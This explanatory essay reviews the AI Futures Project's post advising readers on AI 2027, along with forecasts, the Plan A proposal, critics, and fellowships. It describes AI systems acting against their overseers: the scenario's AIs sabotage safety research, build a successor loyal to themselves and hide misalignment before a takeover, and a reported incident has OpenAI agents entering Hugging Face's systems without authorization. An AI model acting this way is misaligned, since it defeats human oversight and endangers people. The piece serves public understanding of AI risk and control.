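# "What you can do about AI 2027": the AI Futures Project's advice to readers

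## What is the post, and why was it written?

The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* is a short blog post from June 2025 that offers advice to people worried about where artificial intelligence is heading. Twelve weeks earlier, the Project, a small American research nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, had released AI 2027, a detailed story about the coming years with two endings. In one of them, humanity loses control of its future in 2027 and is extinct by 2030. The post suggests what individual readers could do to make that ending less likely, a question the story left open.

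### The AI Futures Project and AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. He left a philosophy PhD to work on AI forecasting and later joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a governance researcher working on scenario planning. He quit in 2024 because, according to his biography on the project's blog, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though forecasters' exact definitions differ.

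Kokotajlo earned much of his reputation as a forecaster with "What 2026 Looks Like", an August 2021 essay that predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it, with hindsight, a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge. But more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI systems that reason in written steps, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but while he worked at OpenAI he could say little in public about the future of AI. By Alexander's account, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. The project says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

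Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published the sequel, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, Larsen joined about six months later, Dean worked out the forecasts for computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

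The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds its models to speed up AI research itself. By early 2026, AI helps OpenBrain make progress on algorithms 50% faster, and in early 2027 its systems take over coding. China steals one of the models, which tightens its race with the US. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Within about a year of automating coding, OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. But it has not achieved alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to keep going. In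 the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. The AIs build successors that serve the AIs' own goals, governments and companies hand them more and more control, robots build more robots, and in 2030 a bioweapon kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, the American systems turn out to be aligned, and people survive.

### A prediction without instructions

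On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their aim is predictive accuracy. They wrote the race ending first, working forward period by period from the present, and added the other branch afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

That branch is a poor guide to action anyway. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland says he tried for a while to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months. The team could not find geopolitical assumptions that made a longer delay look realistic, so the published version relies on luck. OpenBrain's engineers have only a few months to test their fixes, and the fixes happen to work. The decision that saves everyone is also made by a vote in a closed committee, and hardly any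 reader of AI 2027 will ever sit on one like it.

Readers immediately wondered what they should do. In a comment on *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's launch announcement, a software developer who said they were from a third-world country asked what someone without power or money was supposed to do, and whether the answer was to lie down and die. In a forum thread on the scenario, another reader raised the possibility of buying Nvidia shares, moving to the United States, and telling more people about AI 2027 in the hope of putting some pressure on politicians. The group had said in the announcement that its natural focus was forecasting, but that "we might also write about what we think should be done."

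The post appeared on Saturday 28 June 2025, and the blog's feed lists Eli Lifland as its author. A footnote supports this: it gives the forecast of Kokotajlo, who leads the group and is the scenario's first author, in the third person, and then gives a later date as "my median". Lifland had done research on the robustness of AI systems, and at the time he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting programme at RAND, an American policy research institute. He called for urgency even though he expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo did.

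Lifland says he wrote the post because AGI in 2027 is plausible and society "isn't acting with anywhere near the appropriate urgency." He does not mention the readers' comments.

### The most likely year and the median

The meaning of "plausible" here depends on a distinction that has confused many people who read about AI 2027. Forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive are called timelines. People commonly summarize a timeline by either its mode, which is the most likely year, or its median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

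The most likely year and the median year can be years apart. A forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 45% by the end of 2028 and passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. AI timelines tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take much longer than anyone expects. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from April 2025, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noted that the forecasts on two public prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, both peaked in or at the very end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

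In the post's footnote, Lifland reports that Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, with a median estimate of about 2028. Lifland's own median was roughly 2032, and he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 15 to 20%. Medians across the team ranged from 2028 to 2032.

The story was set in 2027 rather than later mostly because of when the team started writing it. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since late 2022, and it moved to 2028 only in February 2025, two months before publication, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland told AXRP that moving the plot back a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and that basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. The title was therefore defensible, but it was always going to mislead people who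 took it for a deadline. The group seems to have accepted this. In November 2025 it added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were somewhat later, and in January 2026 it conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Lifland, whose advice this is, gave AGI a 15 to 20% chance of arriving in the two and a half years after the post, another 30 to 35% between then and 2032, and 50% for everything later. That is roughly seven percentage points a year, both up to the end of 2027 and from then to 2032. In his forecast, 2027 was therefore an early year in a long period of risk, with no sudden jump. His estimates were also changing, and the group's history puts his median at 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 by July.

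### Urgency without certainty

The post opens with the advice to "act with urgency but not certainty", and both parts follow from these forecasts.

Lifland warns that there may be only two years left before humanity's fate is sealed. By his own odds, that is probably wrong, since he gives an 80 to 85% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027. The word "may" keeps the warning accurate, but the exclamation mark at the end makes it sound likelier than 15 to 20%. Still, the case for acting early doesn't require AGI to be likely by 2027, only that the chance is large enough to care about and that useful preparations are slow. Lifland leaves the second premise unstated, but it looks sound for most of what he recommends, because training researchers, passing laws and negotiating with China all take years, and someone who waits until the date is clear will start too late. AGI is also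 only the first step toward catastrophe, so to estimate that risk a reader would also need to judge how likely it is that the AIs turn out misaligned and that nobody stops them. The post gives no number for that.

Because the timing is uncertain, Lifland advises people who cannot contribute now to consider preparing for AGI arriving after 2027. He adds that AI progress may slow down in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived by then. His median forecast implied an even chance of seven years or more before AGI, which is long enough to finish a degree or change careers. However, a footnote points out that people sometimes contribute from positions where it seems difficult. For example, a high-school student founded Encode, an AI advocacy group.

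Lifland also asks readers not to take "extreme uncooperative actions" or do anything that seems very bad by common-sense ethical standards. Uncertainty supports this, since someone who thinks there is a four-in-five chance of more time has much less excuse for such actions than someone who is sure the world will end in two years. But Lifland does not make the rule depend on the forecast. He introduces it with "despite the urgency", and it reads as a limit that would apply even if the date were certain. This seems right, given how much the group's dates have moved.

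### What the post contains, and who read it

Lifland then describes, in six points, a world that would be ready for an intelligence explosion. He gives people inside governments and AI companies one short paragraph, which promises them detailed recommendations later. The group's next big project, AI 2040: Plan A, came out in July 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as "a wish list" rather than another prediction. The rest of the post is for everyone else. Lifland suggests things to read, kinds of professional work with named organisations and fellowships, and things to do outside working hours, including donating.

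The AI Futures Project's archive lists 17 posts for 2025. Most are about forecasts, AI policy or arguments with critics, and "What you can do about AI 2027" is the only one whose title is about what the reader can do.

AI 2027 reached a wide public, but there are no published reader counts for the post. The only visible evidence of its audience is the comment thread, where people were still writing in 2026. Commenters include a volunteer for PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI, who wanted activism on the list, and a programmer who recommended learning to prove mathematically that code is correct. One reader asked how anyone could monitor a chief executive's use of an AI system without monitoring everybody else's, since it is easy to log in under another name. Another said that explaining the risks to friends had only hardened their resistance. Several advertised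 their own projects.

These people cared enough to write, and most had already formed a view. None reports having changed jobs, joined a course or given money because of the post. Nobody seems to have measured its effect in other ways, such as by asking applicants to the fellowships it names how they heard about them.

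## What would a prepared world look like, and how close is it?

In the AI Futures Project's post, Lifland describes a world ready for an intelligence explosion as one that meets six conditions, which he calls some of the group's top priorities, not a full list. By late 2026 two of them look partly met: the public and politicians are worried, and outsiders can see some of what happens inside the leading companies. Alignment research is harder to judge. Safety cases that can stop a release, safeguards against a coup and a deal with China are mostly missing. Nobody can say what effect the post had on any of these.

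### An alert public and visible research

In Lifland's prepared world, governments and the public understand that AGI may arrive soon and will shape humanity's future. Companies disclose what their internal systems can do, and governments have invested tens of billions of dollars in preparing. Without this awareness and preparation, voters would have little reason to demand caution, and officials would start learning about superintelligence during a crisis.

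In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The tens of billions of dollars for preparedness look further off. The Cato Institute describes a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would build up the government's capacity for AI safety research, but it is only a draft.

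Lifland also wants officials on high alert once companies automate their own research, because an intelligence explosion would begin there and could be well under way before outsiders noticed. Government agencies and nonprofits would regularly interview top researchers. Companies would report how much AI speeds up their work, using staff surveys and uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI.

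Some of these numbers now exist. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably helps with the rest too, so the actual speedup could be much higher.

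Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had employee-like access to the company, and that Anthropic could insist on narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are close to the interviews Lifland had in mind and arguably better, since an embedded evaluator can notice things that a researcher wouldn't mention. But the companies chose the arrangements and could presumably end them.

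The law firm Haug Partners, in *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026), describes the administration as laissez-faire until an executive order of 2 June. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Early access would help officials see what is coming, but it depends on the companies' cooperation and doesn't by itself provide the regular interviews or speedup reports that Lifland describes.

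### Safety cases that can stop a release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause catastrophic harm. Lifland wants companies to publish detailed safety cases, and governments, academics and the public to scrutinize them. If the argument is too weak, the company would hold off developing or deploying better AIs. This would address the most direct danger in AI 2027, a company pressing on with a system it can't control.

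A company can make this argument in either of two ways. It can show that its AI is not adversarially misaligned, meaning that the AI isn't working against the people who built it, or it can show that even a hostile AI could not put the world on a "catastrophic path". A footnote explains the phrase with an episode from AI 2027, in which an AI called Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than humanity. This does no visible damage at the time, but Agent-5 is capable and autonomous enough to make the later disaster possible. A safety case therefore has to cover delayed harm as well as immediate harm.

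Testing alone won't establish that an AI isn't hostile. Kokotajlo explains in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a clever enough AI might realise it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Showing that a hostile AI could do no lasting harm is more promising for now, because developers can confine and monitor their systems. But that case became harder to make in July 2026, when OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without authorization (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

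State law has moved partway in this direction. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, becoming the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). However, a framework sets out a company's general procedures, whereas a safety case has to show that a particular system is safe, and work on that system must pause if it fails to. A company with a convincing safety case would be able to say how big the risk is, but at a New York City Council hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not, Gioino reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026).

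A government can stop a release without the public argument over evidence that Lifland describes. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls give the government real power over a developer, but they are a poor substitute for that argument.

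### Alignment research and its priority

Safety cases depend on alignment research, since a company can't show that its AI has safe goals if nobody knows how to give it such goals. Lifland wants well-resourced teams to do this research inside and outside the companies, and society to treat it as a top priority. He doesn't specify a budget or headcount, so there is no agreed target for measuring progress.

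The teams exist, but Hobbhahn told the Senate that capabilities were outpacing alignment and that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses to the group's later plan, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that alignment has advanced alongside capabilities because customers want AIs that behave well. His argument is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much less reassuring about an AI that behaves well only while it waits for a chance to act differently. Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he did not expect anyone to solve these problems in time.

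### Watching the person in charge

Success at alignment would worsen another danger, that a company head or a US president could use AI to seize power. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants would not refuse orders that soldiers or civil servants might refuse. Lifland proposes logging and monitoring every query these leaders make to the models. Companies would also publish each model's specification, which sets out how it should behave, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. Testers would search both for anything that might help a coup.

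This is largely unmet. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo said that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court knew how companies trained their AIs or what the AIs were doing, which makes it hard for them to notice a president using AI unconstitutionally.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a chief executive could log in under another name, which is a real gap in the rule. The reader also asked whether the rule was meant only for the most capable systems, and that suggests a solution. A company could log every session on its strongest unreleased models, whoever opens it. The chief executive would then gain nothing from a false username, and ordinary customers would keep their privacy. Once the model is on sale, a leader could use a customer's account, but the leader's opponents could use the model too, and a coup would probably take far more copies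 of the AI than one account can run.

Deciding who reads the logs is a harder problem. A monitoring team is in a weak position to stop a chief executive it reports to, and so is an agency that reports to the president. John Jerome raises a similar worry about the group's later plan in *What Plan A Cannot Verify* (2026). In a comment on Tremlett's *AI 2040* thread (2026), Jerome says that even if the evidence appears, the people in charge can still explain it away.

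### China, and the plan that followed

Lifland's remaining condition is that the US and China coordinate, so that fear of losing doesn't push either to build AI without a strong safety case. Both would slow development if safety required it. Inspectors and chips with built-in verification features would let each side check the other's compliance.

The US and China are nowhere near this. In October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US would propose a system with China for warning about AI incidents, Stan reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). Such a system would be a useful start, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Liu reports that senators at the September Senate hearing still disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

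The group has put most of its effort into this gap. About a year after the post promised detailed recommendations, the AI Futures Project published them in *AI 2040*, which Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Kokotajlo wrote with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In its scenario, a verified deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten explains how the deal would work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could control where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous electricity use of large data centres. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that both countries could audit, with monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop. The group calculates that a secret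 project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous lead.

Companies would publish all their research and training activity, while customers' conversations would stay about as private as they are now. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that research and training could run in separate data centres from customers' conversations, because limiting the bandwidth between a site's chips makes it very inefficient for training but still lets it answer customers. Publication would also help meet most of the post's other conditions, because outsiders could watch the automation of research, challenge safety cases, study alignment failures and look for hidden loyalties in a model.

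Under the plan, AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s rather than being frozen until 2040. The countries then pause at roughly the level of top human experts and use those AIs to work on alignment. A longer delay would give the deal more time to collapse, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

### Could Plan A happen?

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

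One objection is that no single deal could satisfy both countries. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that Washington would reject these concessions. Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Kokotajlo replied to a similar criticism, in the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* (2026), that the country falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so the US would become keener if China caught up. That doesn't fully answer Friedman, because both governments have to want the same deal at the same time.

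The post that started that discussion also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. Nations would bargain over which training methods to ban while each could wreck the other's economy. Kokotajlo concedes that the structure is loose, and he invites better proposals, but he maintains that transparency plus muddling through would still improve on the present. He told Lawfare he now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, because serious regulation at home would probably be easier to get and would make a deal more likely.

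The technical objection I find hardest to dismiss is that the plan could make its own failure much more dangerous, and it would be strange to leave that objection to diplomats.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) points out that the world's computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that the speedup per tenfold increase was closer to three times, which would still shorten the year to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

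The plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each government would hold kill switches for the other's data centres. As a cruder backup, the US could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily reach them. Forethought doubts that either country would go through with the destruction, because a country that caught the other cheating would have to sacrifice its own data centres too, and eventually most of its economy. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, since governments could add chips later but would struggle to give them up. It is still sympathetic to the plan overall.

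Other critics don't expect superintelligence soon, and if they're right, the plan imposes large burdens for no benefit. Mowshowitz does expect it soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan. He quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who calls the plan's controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. Kokotajlo answers that surveillance and concentrated power would be worse in an AI race, where fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of what they did with it.

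Although the plan's odds are low, Greenblatt argues in Mowshowitz's survey that partial versions would still help. Rodriguez and Cox list smaller steps that governments could take first, including chip tracking, whistleblower protections and a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research.

### Buterin's case for shared defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the standard picture of preparedness relies too much on the leading AI. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) came out twelve days after the post, but it responds to the scenario rather than to Lifland's advice. He objects that the leading AI in the story gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

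In AI 2027, a bioweapon kills nearly everyone. Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and stronger immunity 1.5-fold. Together that is an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. He makes similar arguments about software, where defenders with good AI could find bugs before release, and about persuasion, where people could have their own AI check what they read. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI from trying, though he doesn't claim that humans would win cleanly.

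Much of Buterin's policy list matches Lifland's. He still wants alignment research, transparency from AI companies and slower progress towards superintelligence, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He disagrees with what he calls the mainstream AI safety canon about who should have the technology. In his view, opposing open-source AI, racing to beat China and joining a leading laboratory to help it win all become riskier, because defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead. He would spread AI capabilities widely and put more effort into making the world less vulnerable than into hunting down every threat.

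The weak point of these defences is timing. They need the second-best AI to be close behind the best one and on humanity's side, and somebody has to install the filters and sensors before the attack. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments are stronger if timelines are longer, so a slowdown and shared defences would complement each other. Plan A contains some of both, with open research and a programme of defensive technology in the early 2030s.

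By 2026 Buterin had moved partway towards the group. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says that if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030 he would be closer to the plan's supporters, because the plan is naive but every other option is "naive squared". He isn't confident, so he prefers defences that are worth building either way. He also suggests that the two camps agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have a long history of ignoring red lines they once thought obvious.

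## What does the post tell individuals to do, and what does it leave out?

Few readers will negotiate with China or write a safety case, so most of Lifland's advice concerns smaller actions. The post is a useful directory for people who can change careers, but it offers everyone else much less. Its largest omission is ordinary politics.

### What to read

In the post, Lifland suggests starting with the AGI episodes of two interview podcasts, one hosted by Dwarkesh Patel and the other run by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. He also recommends *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that the US must stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks Aschenbrenner gives too little attention to international coordination and to how hard alignment is. He also lists an essay in which Ajeya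 Cotra explains how ordinary training could produce an AI that deceives the people rating its work and eventually takes over. *AI-Enabled Coups*, another recommendation, covers the danger that prompted Lifland's proposal to log a chief executive's queries.

Readers who want more structure can take an introductory course in technical alignment or AI governance, with a friend or in a group with a facilitator. Lifland advises them to focus on the parts about existential risk.

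A footnote adds a dozen more pieces. It sensibly pairs Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster, with Paul Christiano's partial rebuttal. But none of the essays argues that AGI is far off or that the danger is exaggerated, and anyone about to leave a job over this should also read at least one good sceptic.

### Where to work

Lifland lists six kinds of professional work. He describes them as some of the most common, which doesn't mean they are the most useful.

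Lifland starts with policy and forecasting. Researchers work out which AI policies would do a lot of good and could realistically pass, and advocates try to get governments to adopt them. This work is hard to avoid because several of the conditions for a prepared world would probably need new laws. For newcomers, he names the Horizon, IAPS, Pivotal and ERA fellowships. Horizon trains fellows in skills such as memo writing and then helps them find a host organisation, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, review draft legislation and work on technical guidelines under an expert mentor, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Lifland also points to RAND, the research centre GovAI and "our very own AI Futures Project".

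Technical researchers look for ways to align AI systems, or to control them so that even a misaligned one can't do much harm. Others test what the systems can do and what goals they seem to have, which gives officials and the public stronger evidence than a company's assurances. The entry route into this work is MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows spend 12 weeks on their own research project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and full-time fellows receive $19,200 plus housing. Lifland also highlights Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

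Some people could instead build AI tools that help society cope with AI. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) groups these into tools for knowing what is true, tools for coordinating, and tools aimed at particular risks. For example, a programmer might build software that helps negotiators find terms both sides could accept. Lifland names no fellowship or employer for this kind of work, so it's the hardest of the six to act on.

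People in communications and journalism can help the public understand when AGI might come and what it would do. Lifland names the Tarbell Fellowship, which pays for journalists to spend nine months in newsrooms such as the *Guardian*, Bloomberg and NBC News. Its organisers hope fellows will influence the public debate and hold AI companies to account.

Information security specialists protect the companies' research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and China catches up in AI 2027 by stealing them. The post's main text doesn't say how to enter the field. Newer routes include M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals listed in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), and the systems security track at MATS.

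AI safety organisations also need managers and operations staff to hire people, run offices and manage projects. Lifland sends readers to the 80,000 Hours and AISafety.com job boards for these jobs.

### Is it worth applying?

Lifland acknowledges in a footnote that the fellowships are selective, but tells readers to "err on the side of applying". MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers for summer 2026, an offer rate of roughly 5.4%. The applicant pool was two and a half times as large as it had been three cohorts earlier.

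Submitting several applications gives much better odds than submitting one, at least in theory. If each application has a chance p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one offer from n applications is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5.4% each, five applications give a 24% chance, ten give 43%, and 13 are needed to exceed 50%.

In practice the outcomes are correlated, because the same CV, references and skills go into every application. Suppose that one applicant in five has a 23% chance at each programme and the other four have a 1% chance. The average is still 5.4%, but only 19% of people get an offer from five applications, and 26% from ten. After five applications, the stronger applicants have a 73% chance of an offer, while the others have about 5%.

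Most people don't know which group they belong to, and rejections are evidence about it. In this example, somebody who has failed five times has a 7% chance of being one of the stronger applicants, down from 20% before applying. A long run of rejections is therefore a good reason to get feedback or try a different kind of work before sending the same application again. Applying to many mentors within MATS doesn't get around the problem either, since everyone faces the same early screening and can receive only one offer.

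Applying still takes little time compared with what an offer is worth. MATS tells people to set aside a few hours for the first stage, and only those who advance to the coding test spend another three to five hours on it. If each application took eight hours on average, applicants would spend about 150 hours per offer at a 5.4% success rate. MATS also encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. Lifland's advice therefore seems right for a reader with some relevant skills, as long as they expect to be rejected a few times.

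People who get into these programmes seem to do well. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Binghamton University reports that Horizon finds hosts for nearly all its fellows and that most receive several offers. But the programmes chose these people because they were promising, and many might have found such jobs anyway. Garg, writing from outside the programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes spending several months applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success.

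Readers who want to act on Lifland's post right away may also have to wait months for something to apply for. Applications for the MATS programme starting in January 2027 were open for less than three weeks, in August and September 2026. cleverhack notes that many winter programmes had closed by October and recommends filling in expression-of-interest forms while nothing is open.

### Choosing between the options

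Lifland doesn't rank the six kinds of work, and he gives readers little help deciding which would suit them. A nurse, a retired diplomat and a 19-year-old who is good at mathematics all get the same list, with links to 80,000 Hours for individual advice. Leaving out a ranking is partly defensible, since the best choice for the diplomat is probably a poor one for the student. But he could have said which kinds of work had the greatest shortage of people, or what someone would need to start in each.

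Holden Karnofsky, whose series *The Most Important Century* is in the footnoted reading, had earlier warned people against rushing into a poorly fitting job. The warning makes sense even for someone in a hurry, because a weak researcher uses up a mentor's time and may burn out within a year, while a good civil servant who stays in that job could help later. It is consistent with Lifland's advice to apply widely, since applicants don't have to take the job, but it conflicts with the urgency of a post that warns of two years left.

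Savings would also affect who can follow the advice. A 12-week fellowship with no guaranteed job at the end is feasible for someone with six months' expenses in the bank, but often not for someone in debt. Lifland doesn't discuss household finances or what to do if AI takes a reader's job. He may have left this out because his subject is how to improve humanity's chances, and savings wouldn't help anyone survive the race ending. Still, his median estimate for AGI was about 2032, so most readers would have to cover several years of living expenses before then.

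### Talking and giving

Lifland suggests that people who keep their jobs contribute to public debate, talk openly with friends and family, and donate. He expects reasonable voices on blogs, social media and podcasts to matter more as AI improves and the stakes rise. Students can join their college's AI safety club or found one.

Talking to people about AI is free, but it can backfire. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post, replying to the reader whose friends had become more resistant, said it is extraordinarily hard to convince people that something harmless today will suddenly become catastrophic. Convincing people is probably easier now, since far more of them worry about AI than in mid-2025.

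Lifland says many AI safety organisations are short of money. He recommends donating through Manifund, a website that lists projects seeking funding, or to any organisation on his own list of places to work. The AI Futures Project is on both lists, and he invites anyone thinking of giving more than $200,000 to email the group for advice. He is open about the connection, but large donors should also get advice from someone who isn't seeking donations.

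The funder Coefficient Giving also considers AI safety underfunded relative to the size of the risk, and notes that philanthropists spent roughly $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023. But the best-known organisations in an underfunded field may already have as much money as they can use, so a donor would do better to ask an organisation what it would do with another $1,000 than to pick a familiar name from Lifland's list.

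Small donations might also matter more if the AI boom ended. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that many of AI safety's biggest funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One commenter put the chance of this above 10%. Another suggested that funding might then be worth much less, presumably because AI progress would also have slowed.

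### The missing politics

Lifland mentions organised advocacy in one sentence, saying it "may also play an important role". He doesn't suggest writing to, calling or visiting an elected official, although most of the prepared world he describes depends on what governments do.

The most substantial exchange under the post is about this gap. A volunteer for PauseAI described lobbying state and federal officials, holding a protest and running a local chapter while keeping an unrelated job. The office of the volunteer's representative had said that repeated calls and emails had made it more aware of AI risk. Another reader urged caution, replying that activism over the past 20 years had been at least as likely to make things worse as better. The volunteer answered that PauseAI was careful in the ways that mattered, and that people worried about AI had been counterproductively cautious. In the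 volunteer's view, beginners' mistakes won't end the world, so people should do something sensible and get better at it.

Neither of them had much evidence. The sceptic gave no examples, and a politician's office has good reason to be polite to a constituent who keeps calling. But the volunteer was right that the field had neglected the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that AI safety work has traditionally excluded the public by design, and suggests that worries about jobs and fairness could bring more people in. However, a movement built on those worries may end up asking for something other than safe superintelligence.

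After the November 2026 midterm elections, Lifland's single sentence looks much too short. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million. All 11 candidates targeted by two groups from the populist wing of AI politics lost, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Campaigns often choose opponents who are already weak, and people vote against data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. But politicians will notice that 56% of voters in an exit poll Gage cites called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

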